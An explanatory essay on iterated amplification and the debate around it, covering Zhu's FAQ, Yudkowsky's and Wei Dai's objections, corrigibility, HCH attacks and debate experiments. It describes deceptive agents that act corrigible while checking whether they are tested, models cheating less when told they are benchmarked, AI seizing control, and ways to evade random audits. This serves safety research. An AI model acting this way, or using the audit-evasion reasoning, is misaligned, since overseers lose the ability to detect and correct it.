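# Iterated amplification: how other researchers explained and criticised it

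## Alex Zhu's FAQ and the argument that each round stays safe

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems that can do more than the people who supervise them. It comes from Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center. Most ways of training an AI need somebody to judge its outputs. A person can judge a translation or a short program, but no one could judge a vast engineering plan without help if it came from a system that knows more engineering than any human. Christiano proposes using the AI that already exists as the supervisor's assistants.

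The loop has two steps. Start with a weak agent, A, which answers simple questions acceptably. In the amplification step, a person takes a question too hard for A, breaks it into parts, hands the parts to many copies of A and puts the answers together. Call this slow, expensive arrangement Amplify(A). It can do things that no single copy can. The distillation step trains one fast model to do what Amplify(A) does, or to do what Amplify(A) approves of. That model replaces A, and the loop begins again:

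A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(A(n)))

The person and the copies together form the overseer. They supply the training signal for the new model and check what comes out.

Christiano likens the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations uses those suggestions to find better moves, and training then teaches the network to suggest the better moves directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in 2018 that the comparison fails on the point that matters for safety. The rules of Go determine who has won, so an outside score corrects every round. Iterated amplification has no such score, so whatever keeps a later round safe has to be preserved through all the rounds before it.

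### The FAQ and the aim of the scheme

For some time this argument received little public scrutiny. Wei Dai, who became one of the scheme's closest readers, worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion.

On 1 July 2018 Alex Zhu published *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, after a period of confusion about the scheme and many conversations with Christiano. Earlier drafts contained serious errors, which Christiano asked Zhu to correct. Zhu had made them despite talking to the inventor repeatedly, which suggests how hard the scheme was to understand from the blog posts alone. Yudkowsky, reading the FAQ, was unwilling to argue with it at length until he knew whether Christiano endorsed it. Zhu then added a note saying that Christiano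 would have put many small points differently but endorsed the text as a reasonable representation of his views. Christiano included the FAQ as an appendix to *Iterated Amplification*, his own sequence of posts on the scheme. One reader later called it a major factor in their decision to work on the agenda.

Zhu's stated goal is to let people build arbitrarily powerful assistants that only try to help their operators and that can compete with unaligned AI. An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that misreads a request and orders the wrong part is therefore still aligned. One that plots against its operator is not aligned, even if it does good work. Zhu says such assistants would help people who were trying to prevent nuclear war or make centuries' worth of philosophical progress, but would not achieve these things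 by themselves.

The demand for competitiveness comes from imagining an arms race in which two countries are building powerful AI, both know the danger, and neither is willing to fall behind. A safe method that isn't competitive will go unused. In Zhu's hopeful version, both countries use Christiano's method, and the AI assistants help them broker a treaty that gives them time for deeper safety work. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. This rules out staying safe by having the slow, heavily supervised Amplify(A) do all the work forever.

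Discussions of amplification often refer to HCH, its idealised limit. The deliberately recursive name stands for "humans consulting HCH". In the standard illustration, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down an endless tree. In weak HCH, copies can only pass questions down and answers up. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory. Most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, but by the time of the FAQ Christiano used it to mean the strong one.

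Zhu warns against two misreadings. The boxes in the tree should hold a corrigible AI assistant, not a human. No distilled model thinks like an HCH either; the nearest thing to one appears briefly during amplification, when copies of an agent divide up a task. HCH is meant to describe the kind of thinking against which the assistants' reasoning should be judged. Zhu admitted to still being confused about what it means for an HCH to "approve" of an agent's thinking, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the idea.

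### Approval, explanations and audits

The safety argument begins by having Christiano's agent seek short-term approval, since teaching an AI all of human values looks hopeless. For each action it considers, the agent predicts something like the score from 1 to 5 that the overseer would give on seeing the action. It needs very little understanding of people to predict that they would give a low score to being killed or deceived.

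Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that an approval-seeking agent will switch off when the overseer presses the off button, even if its picture of the overseer is slightly wrong, because it can still easily predict that the overseer wants it to. If an agent instead had long-term goals of its own and cooperated only because cooperation served them, a slight difference between its goals and the overseer's would make the two adversaries.

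Such an agent might learn only to look good. Zhu answers that the overseer also trains the agent to explain itself, in as much detail as the overseer asks for. Zhu compares this to a meticulous boss questioning an employee about a report. If the employee lied about how they produced it, their explanations will eventually be inconsistent. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees honest answers, and claims only that honesty is probably the easiest way to earn the reward if someone competent is checking.

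The new model may be far more capable than any person, so a person working alone may not be competent to oversee it. The overseer is instead Amplify(A), a person with a crowd of trusted assistants. Distillation aims for a model stronger than A but much weaker than Amplify(A), which Zhu describes as two steps forward and one step back. The overseer is therefore always stronger than the new model, and might be able to follow its reasoning even though a single person could not.

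Thorough checking takes a lot of work, and checking everything would eliminate the speed that distillation is meant to provide. So the overseer checks at random and punishes very heavily when it finds subversion. Zhu compares this to tax evasion under a government that tortures evaders' families, where even a 99% chance of getting away with it would not tempt anyone.

Zhu gives no formula, but a toy calculation shows what the argument needs. Let *a* be the chance that the overseer audits a given action, and *d* the chance that an audit of a subversive action detects the subversion. Let *G* be the agent's gain from subversion that goes unnoticed and *P* the penalty if the overseer catches it. The overseer catches a subversive act with probability *ad*, so the act does not pay when

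*adP* > (1 − *ad*)*G*.

If audits cover 1% of actions and detect everything they should, *P* must exceed 99*G*. If they detect only half, *P* must exceed 199*G*, and if they detect one case in a hundred, *P* must exceed 9,999*G*. At *d* = 0 the left side is zero, so no penalty is large enough to work.

The trainers can run more audits and set the penalty as high as they like, but they can't choose *d*, which depends on whether the overseer understands the model well enough to recognise subversion when examining it directly. Christiano calls the task of giving the overseer that understanding informed oversight. Zhu lists its main ingredient, extracting comprehensible descriptions of a machine's thinking, as a major open problem and the one Christiano was working on most at the time.

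The tax story also makes the scheme look a little better than it is, because it relies on a fear of punishment that a model in training need not have. The penalty is a large negative reward, and training adjusts the model away from whatever earned it. When the same inequality holds, training discourages subversion on average, but when *d* is too low, the unnoticed cases outweigh the punished ones and training encourages the kind of subversion that the audits miss.

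During training, the people in charge can limit *G*, what a cheating model stands to gain, but after deployment they may not be able to. Christiano, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), compared a world that has handed its work to AI with an employer of 100 billion people. In a failure there, the employees may seize the machinery the employer could have used to hire someone else, which is very different from petty embezzlement. An agent that succeeds at this avoids *P* entirely. Audits can deter only while someone can still impose the penalty, so they have to remove the disposition to subvert before the stakes get that high.

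### What an overseer can fail to see

Yudkowsky's sharpest objection, which he calls the X-and-only-X problem, concerns *d*. Suppose the trainers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can test for X, solving cubes, by running the program and counting its moves, then reward it accordingly. But a program that also switched the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals could still earn full marks. The trainers wanted a program built only to solve cubes, and a cube-solving score does not measure that. A careful team therefore has a second, much harder problem that a team unconcerned with safety can ignore.

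Yudkowsky saw one clear solution, which was to imitate a trustworthy person exactly. The imitation would have that person's properties and no hidden others. He thought the idea was valuable but doubted that anyone could use it, because imitating something perfectly can take more ability than outdoing it. A human is far cleverer than a pocket calculator, for example, but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. He argued that by the time a machine could imitate a person exactly, it would already be dangerous. If the imitation only had to be good enough that people couldn't tell the difference, it could again have any harmful property that people can't detect.

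Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his scheme never relied on it. The first part of his answer is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer gets access to the trainee's internal workings, for instance by sharing some of its internal parameters with a model trained to explain it. The overseer could then tell that an action had been chosen partly for its side effect. In the cube case, it would look for what had favoured the signals when the program was made. The second part is a search for situations in which a model would behave badly, or for proof that there are none, because an overseer who only watches ordinary behaviour may never see the rare cases where the model behaves badly.

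He called both problems hard, and told Yudkowsky that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed. They agreed on what the scheme needs but disagreed about whether anyone could supply it, and the exchange doesn't settle that. The cube-testers in Yudkowsky's example look only at outputs, whereas the overseer in the reply can also inspect the model's internals, though how much can be learned from them is an empirical question.

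Wei Dai found a more formal gap. The argument that every round stays safe is an induction, which requires showing that the first agent is safe and that if one agent is safe, so is the next. Christiano had required each agent to meet two guarantees. The performance guarantee is that the agent does well on average, and the control guarantee is that it never works against its overseer's control, even in rare cases. Dai questioned whether Distill(Amplify(A)) meets both guarantees if Amplify(A) does.

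Dai pointed out that this does not follow. If distillation introduces some obscure form of subversion, the overseer has to notice it and disapprove. An overseer that performs well on average could still miss it. The control guarantee does not rule this out either, because it covers only the overseer's own conduct, not its ability to detect misconduct in others.

The induction therefore needs a third guarantee, which has two parts. The overseer must be able to detect any violation of the control guarantee in the agents it will have to train, and it must be able to detect when those agents lack this same ability. The second part is needed because each trainee becomes part of the next overseer. A model that behaves perfectly but cannot spot subversion would pass a check on its conduct, and the induction would fail one round later, when that model is doing the checking. Dai allowed that Christiano's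 performance guarantee might already imply the third guarantee, depending on which cases the average covers. Stating it separately means that *d* in the toy calculation has to stay high in every round, even as the models grow more complex.

### The basin of corrigibility

Small losses over many rounds are a danger even if no assistant is secretly plotting. If each round independently had a 99% chance of preserving what matters, the chance of preserving it through a hundred rounds would be only about 37%. Zhu raises the same concern with a chain of delegation, in which a well-meaning assistant asks another to keep an eye on things, that one asks another, and the hundredth ends up pursuing a badly distorted version of the original wish.

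Zhu grants that this would happen to alignment alone, but says Christiano wants each round to pass on corrigibility. Christiano uses the word broadly, whereas others often mean little more by it than respecting an off switch. For him, a corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they did not, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. It also helps ensure that their AI systems keep doing these things.

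He argues that corrigibility is self-correcting. An agent with slightly wrong values will ordinarily build successors with the same wrong values. A corrigible agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate, so it asks questions, accepts correction and builds successors that understand the overseer better. A range of imperfect starting points therefore leads to the same acceptable outcome, and Christiano calls this range a broad basin of attraction. He compares the situation to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where others had imagined walking on a balance beam. If he is right, the 37% figure is misleading, because errors in one round tend to shrink in the next.

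Christiano accepts that some small changes to such an agent would make it lose its corrigibility, and that designers have to build agents whose likely successors stay corrigible. He also grants that an agent which has learned corrigibility can fail on unfamiliar inputs, like any other learned system, so designers cannot rely on the basin to prevent that kind of failure.

Yudkowsky accepts that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. But he thinks deference conflicts with how intelligent thought normally works, so training on human-labelled examples is unlikely to find that core. He compares a deferential AI to a superintelligence that sincerely believes 51 is prime. Such a mind is possible, but it would have to protect the belief from everything else it knows, including the fact that 3 times 17 is 51, and keep protecting it as it became smarter and rewrote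 its own thinking. Christiano answers that judging whether somebody is being misled is easier than devising the deception, and that smarter agents will predict their overseers better. This is a good reply to the worry that an agent would not know what its overseer wants, but a weaker one to the worry that a smarter agent might stop caring what its overseer wants.

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, makes a related point about the older idea of corrigibility, which he compares to rule utilitarianism. An agent that fully trusts its own reasoning does better by dropping the rule and calculating each case. To stay deferential, it must never become confident in certain parts of its own reasoning, though it routinely becomes confident about other things. Gillen thinks this is possible in principle but very hard to achieve in a realistic general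 reasoner, and he sees no basin of attraction around this version of corrigibility. His argument applies less to an agent that seeks approval and has no further goal for the rule to obstruct, but whether training would produce such an agent is again an open question.

Zhu explained the broad basin in the FAQ but, in the discussion below it, suspected that the basin consisted of agents that merely seem corrigible until they have a chance to turn on their overseers. Such an agent might spend 99% of its thinking on doing exactly what a corrigible agent would do, and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it was still being tested. An overseer who examined its explanations would find nothing wrong.

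Christiano replied that this agent was never in the basin. The basin deals with gradual drift, and a sudden betrayal is a separate event that needs separate defences, of which he named three. Adversarial training means trying to construct situations that would trigger the betrayal, perhaps using an adversary with access to the agent's internal state. Verification means trying to establish good behaviour over whole ranges of inputs at once. Interpretability means looking inside the model for reasoning about whether to betray. The reply is consistent, but it means that corrigibility no longer explains why rounds stay safe against a deceptive model. The case for that rests on methods that were still mostly aspirations in 2018.

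Some models from 2026 notice when they are being tested, which is part of what Zhu feared. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that a suspicion of being tested influenced a substantive choice by its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) experimented on a related model by adding one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, whereas the same line had lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

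The audit argument assumes that the agent can't know which actions will be audited, because the overseer picks them after the agent has acted. This evidence weakens that assumption, though it doesn't show a model waiting for a chance to misbehave. If thorough audits happen only in training, an agent that can tell training from deployment knows when they have stopped, and the effective value of *a* drops to zero.

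Christiano's best guess was that roughly half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether anything like gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network during training, could ever provide a guarantee about worst cases. The other half was about whether people can combine many safe agents into a stronger one, the step before distillation, without giving the combined agent a new and unsafe purpose.

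## Whether a task can be divided without losing what keeps it safe

The amplification step assumes that a person can break a hard question into parts that weaker assistants can answer. Their answers may never combine into an answer to the whole question, or they may combine into something nobody involved intended. The obvious way to keep the parts safe is to make them small, but small parts are harder to combine into an answer.

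### From IQ 180 to IQ 120

In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Zhu defends division with a chain of estimates about Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem in number theory that stayed open for more than 350 years. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make one year of that person's progress, and that the same exchange rate holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

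2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The exact numbers hardly matter. If each step down multiplied the time by 1,000, the total would be 2 trillion years and the person would still get there. The argument only needs every factor to be finite, so that anyone on the ladder could reach any of the ideas given enough time. Zhu defends this on the grounds that hard insights are chains of easier ones, and that Christiano believes in a threshold of intelligence, with chimpanzees below it, above which a reasoner can get anywhere by reflecting for long enough. To support the first premise, Zhu adds that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. He gives no such support for the factor of 100.

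The chain also describes one person who thinks for two billion years and can build on all of it, whereas amplification uses many copies that each work briefly. If each worked for a day, the job would take about 730 billion copies, and none could read more than a small fraction of what the others had written. Zhu sketches how they might split a maths problem into thinking of approaches and trying each one. Thinking of approaches then splits into picking out features of the problem and asking whether anyone has solved something similar. Subjects that take years to learn are harder to split up. If the copies know no calculus and have to design a rocket, Zhu falls back on strong HCH, in which they share a memory. The copies would then be like ants in a colony, doing the work of a larger system. Zhu was still somewhat confused about how this would work.

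Yudkowsky had objected to much the same picture earlier in 2018. Christiano had described to him a crowd of people who live for a single day and route messages to one another, with no one seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called it a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But the man has no say in what the room orders at a restaurant, because he can't tell which messages are about food. Similarly, the workers' good intentions can only affect what the workers understand.

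Eliezer Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus and that no everyday metaphor explains well enough for engineering. He imagined a crowd of workers who each start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He argued that either the crowd never invents the technique, or it does so because the workers are carrying out the steps of a program much more intelligent than they are. In the second case, the workers' good intentions would not determine what the program does.

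Zhu's FAQ concedes a milder version of this problem. In its example, an operator wants more revenue for YouTube, and one group of agents proposes raising the number of views. Another group, which was never told about the revenue goal, raises the view count by counting every view three times, even though all the agents were trying to help. Zhu lists how to combine agents safely as an open problem.

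Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from optimization pressures that push a system towards something its users don't want. He would start with weak agents that do no such optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that a group of well-meaning agents could still set up a harmful optimizer, and that the scheme would then face the original problem again. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work, and he wanted to settle this by running experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

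This makes safety depend on the questions the workers ask one another instead of on their characters, which is an improvement because an overseer can inspect a question. But innocent questions can also lead to bad results, as Christiano (2018) shows in *Universality and security amplification*. Suppose someone in the tree asks what the user wants, gets back a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The answer is a plan that serves the description, including its mistakes, and a user who tries to correct those mistakes becomes an obstacle to the plan. Christiano advised asking instead what to do given that the description is only a best guess, which leaves a reason to check with the user. The person dividing the task therefore has to be sensible and also know which kinds of optimization cause trouble, and Christiano was counting on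 theoretical progress to identify them.

### Why the pieces have to be small

More workers also means more chances for one of them to go wrong. Suppose that each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of turning against the group. Among a million copies, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A simple remedy for independent failures is to give every question to three copies and take the majority answer. The majority then fails only if at least two copies fail on the same question. If each copy fails on one question in a million, that happens about three times in a trillion, so over a million questions the risk of even one bad majority is about three in a million. Christiano calls this kind of remedy reliability amplification and thinks it is probably possible.

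It doesn't protect against what he calls an attack, a message that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Copies of one person share that person's weak points, so if ten of them read the argument, all ten stop cooperating. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the AI safety researcher William Saunders (2018) points out that the first copy to do so can send the argument to others. The 63% may therefore be the chance of losing the whole group.

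This could happen without a saboteur. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described in 2022 how a worker deep in the tree might ignore the assigned question and send back a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it up. More persuasive messages crowd out less persuasive ones at every level, whether or not they are true, and because the tree is exponentially large, there is a lot of selection for persuasiveness.

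Christiano's defence is to keep each piece too simple to contain an attack. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that Q would come up if he picked a question at random using some mixture of harmless methods. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that corrupts an individual, and k₀ the complexity of the questions that nobody can break down any further. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can cut every dangerous question into pieces simpler than k_A, and nobody has to read the original. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one person, and a group made of such groups should be harder still to attack. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one, and hoped somebody would find a better one.

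The parts of a divided question are simpler because they leave out context. Someone asked when an event happened, for example, can't tell whether the question came from an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. By Christiano's figures, if every question splits into 16 parts, each part has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the question it came from, so someone who sees only the part should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that question.

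Saunders gave names to the two kinds of overseer that readers had been mixing up. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and can read as much of it as the time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, and has to pass anything larger along to other copies unread. Christiano felt fairly safe in assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between the attacks would begin. Saunders worked out how much a person could see at each size:

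| What the overseer sees | 10⁸ inputs (about 27 bits), probably safe | 10³⁰ inputs (about 100 bits), probably unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The lower figure is based on how many queries a search could cover. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random queries would, which makes it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million random queries. His intuition was that such a search would find no successful attacks on a careful overseer.

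A set of 10⁸ inputs is also small enough that a lookup table could replace the person. At 200,000 responses a year per person, filling the table would take about 500 person-years. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a vast number of lookups in such a table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. Any intelligence in the system must come from how the entries combine, and people would have to work out much of that explicitly beforehand, including how to do philosophy. Christiano hoped for a small core of reasoning from which enough lookups could produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought. If amplification worked well, he put the odds at 50-50 between a core that people explicitly understood and a messy one learned from humans.

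Saunders became more nervous about the scheme after working this out, and warned others against counting the same evidence for both versions. High-bandwidth oversight sounds plausible because it resembles ordinary teamwork, but Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work. A reader who adds the plausibility of the first to Christiano's confidence in the second will be overconfident in both.

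### What small pieces leave out

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, asked what an overseer loses by seeing so little of a task, and used translation as an analogy. Someone who speaks French and English can translate a sentence well without being able to say how. The knowledge is stored in the connections of the brain, and the person can use it only when they see a whole sentence in context, so dividing the sentence makes that knowledge unavailable.

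Christiano agreed that this was true of translation. He proposed to keep dividing the task anyway and let the quality fall, until the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, which can respond only to the billion most common queries. It would have to learn what it lacked from the outside world, including from human translators.

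Dai worried that helping someone, like translating, depends on skills people can't fully explain. A helper builds up a picture of the person, works out what an ambiguous request probably means, and balances the request against the person's other wishes and their need to stay in control. An overseer who sees ten words at a time will read instructions too literally and often won't notice that they are ambiguous. Large pieces risk corrupting the overseer, but small ones leave out much of the knowledge that made the overseer worth consulting. Learning from outsiders has the same problem, because large exchanges could corrupt them and small ones would miss their tacit knowledge. Dai therefore saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

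Christiano's own calculation makes the dilemma sharper, because the 5 bits removed from each piece for security are part of the context that Dai thinks a helpful person needs.

Christiano answered by narrowing the property that dividing a task has to preserve. Dai had imagined an AI that was asked to make some money and hacked a bank undetectably, not knowing that its user would think this wrong. Christiano did not count this as incorrigible. He would have if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had cut back the usual ways of keeping people informed. An agent has to do those things deliberately, so he thought they were much easier to rule out than ignorance. He planned to avoid incorrigible acts reliably, find out whether doing so creates a basin of attraction around good outcomes, and make the system competent enough to be inside it. He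 thought a competent agent could probably avoid hacking the bank, and that a mistake of that size wouldn't push the system out of the basin anyway.

Dai acknowledged misreading Christiano's use of "corrigibility", and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive. The distinction preserves the claim that the system isn't working against its user, but leaves its usefulness in doubt. A core that starts out bad at reading people has to become good at it through amplification alone, and nobody had shown that it would. The innocent hack and the incorrigible one can also look identical from outside, so telling them apart again depends on informed oversight.

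### Experiments on dividing work

Some of this can be tested. Christiano had tried a game in which two people disagree about what a picture shows. They support their claims with simpler ones, first about pointed ears and then about the angle between two lines, until they disagree about a single pixel, which a judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed that the honest player wins quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images even if no overseer ever saw a whole one.

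The non-profit Ought, with Christiano on its board, took up the question more systematically in the project it presented in *Factored Cognition* (2018). Saunders had posed the challenge as a textbook problem, to be solved by people who don't know the subject and have 15 minutes each with the book. A small group was unlikely to manage that without further tricks, and from early on Ought discussed storing solutions for reuse and automating some of the splitting, to imitate much larger trees. Experiments were therefore less able to settle the question than Christiano had suggested to Yudkowsky. If a small group succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the task could be divided, but a failure might only mean that the tree was too small.

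A clearer result came from debate, a related proposal in which two AIs defend opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters split a claim into subclaims, argue about one of them and split it again, until they reach something the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported on trials with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions. They found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasion and shifting definitions, but then found one they couldn't stop, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find.

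Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always say which would be able to factor the number. They thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. The physics arguments were harder to judge because honest ones were also long and fragile. Two honest argument trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to reach the right verdict. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and nobody knows which, a debate that checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

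They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might limit amplification as much as debate. Researchers hoped that both methods would let people trust a tree too large to read by checking well-chosen parts of it, but this fails if nobody can choose those parts well.

In 2022, Wentworth argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans divide problems badly. When a critic replied that start-ups with more staff sell for more money, Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Start-up sales also don't show whether a group can succeed when no member does a large share of the thinking, which is the question here. A single subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial could make this approach to alignment fail.

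Dai, though also sceptical of HCH, doubted that companies were a fair comparison, because economists trace most of the waste in organisations to members who want different things, and copies of one person want the same thing. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination trouble in start-ups of about 20 people who did share a goal. Prices, for instance, are useful even among friends because they show people what things cost others. Neither had evidence about a tree of identical workers with unlimited free labour, so the experience of companies makes it seem unlikely that tasks are easy to divide, but doesn't show that it's impossible.

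*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments by changing the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the hidden error. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. The prover earns points when the estimator's new probabilities conflict with the old one in the direction the prover predicted, and a human judges the last claim. Suppose that one of *q* subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false, and the prover can't reliably point to a probability that is far off, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscating the argument.

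They prove that an estimator can compete in this way using computing power comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win as well, the argument must be stable. This means that if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main answer has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. For example, the claim that most studies find a drug works has a ρ of 4 if two-thirds of them find that it does. If a claim needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true, ρ is as large as *q*, because a single error can change the main answer. The size of ρ matters because training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels and ten subclaims at each, that is about 64 debates for a ρ of 4 and about 1,000 for a claim that needs every subclaim to be true.

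The long, fragile arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano are of this second kind, and the protocol rejects them, including the true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean instead. That would work for Zhu's example, since a checker can verify a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line without understanding it, but it wouldn't help with Dai's question of what a user meant. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so each split must produce only a few. In July 2026 the team corrected the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. Barnes had admired the mathematics in 2025 but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that divide tasks.

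Experiments with trained models have given mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate on code, logic and mathematics with AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate did better than having a single AI advise the judge, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. An overseer limited to a few words at a time might well fall below that level.

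In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages for up to 100 rounds, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. The debates did not become more truthful. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what gradient-based training can learn, and deny that small scale explains the failure. But they started from a model with a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability before the training began, and they trained the estimator on its accuracy instead of on the payoffs in the theorem. Their result is a reason for caution about training such a system, but weaker evidence about whether a stronger pair of models could play the game.

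## Wei Dai on human error and philosophy inside HCH

If people learned to divide any task and find every hidden mistake in an argument, iterated amplification could come close to its ideal, HCH, an endless tree of copies of one person. Every answer would still depend on that person's judgment, and Wei Dai repeatedly asked what would happen if the person was not safe. The argument that each round stays safe starts with a trusted human, and in 2018 Dai warned AI designers against taking that starting point for granted.

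Dai used the term "human safety problems" for the ways human values and judgment fail, drawing on a comparison with machine learning. Trained systems often fail under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those they trained in, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults.

### How human values can fail

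Dai described two problems, the first of which can arise without bad intentions. A helpful AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up. It could invent something like social media but much harder to resist. Someone might ask it for moral advice and get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that tries to find out what people most want is in effect searching for whatever their values respond to most strongly, and some of what it finds will be flaws in those values. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities already exploit such a flaw in the part of the brain that judges how much good a person is doing.

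One reader objected that gut feeling is the real safety check, because it stops people from acting on grand theories that call for mass murder. Dai answered with a case that people have never had to judge by gut feeling. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Leaving the game running could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere, even though it may look like the cautious choice. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better.

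The comparison with machine learning also changed Dai's view of how much can go wrong. Dai had thought of people as having something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but now thought it more likely that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly outside it. People would want to consult HCH about questions that no one has faced before, which are the ones most likely to lie outside that region.

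The second problem is deliberate manipulation. If powerful AIs serve different owners, each owner can gain by using an AI to change other people's values. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence because an attacker's AI can learn from a simple test, such as whether the target has started doing what the attacker wants. A defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People could cut off all contact with outsiders, but their moral development would suffer. Those who think their values are simple and final would have an advantage, since they lose nothing by blocking every message that might change their minds.

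Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) describes a result in which AIs lost their persuasive advantage over humans when they had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. Much of that advantage therefore seems to come from speed and volume. Low-bandwidth oversight would limit how much the overseer reads, but not what an AI can say to an ordinary user.

### What more copies can fix

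Majority voting is the simplest form of reliability amplification, which Zhu applies in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* to agents that are right only some of the time, say 80%. As an illustration, take three answerers who are each right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

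With 21 answerers, the figure rises to 99.9%.

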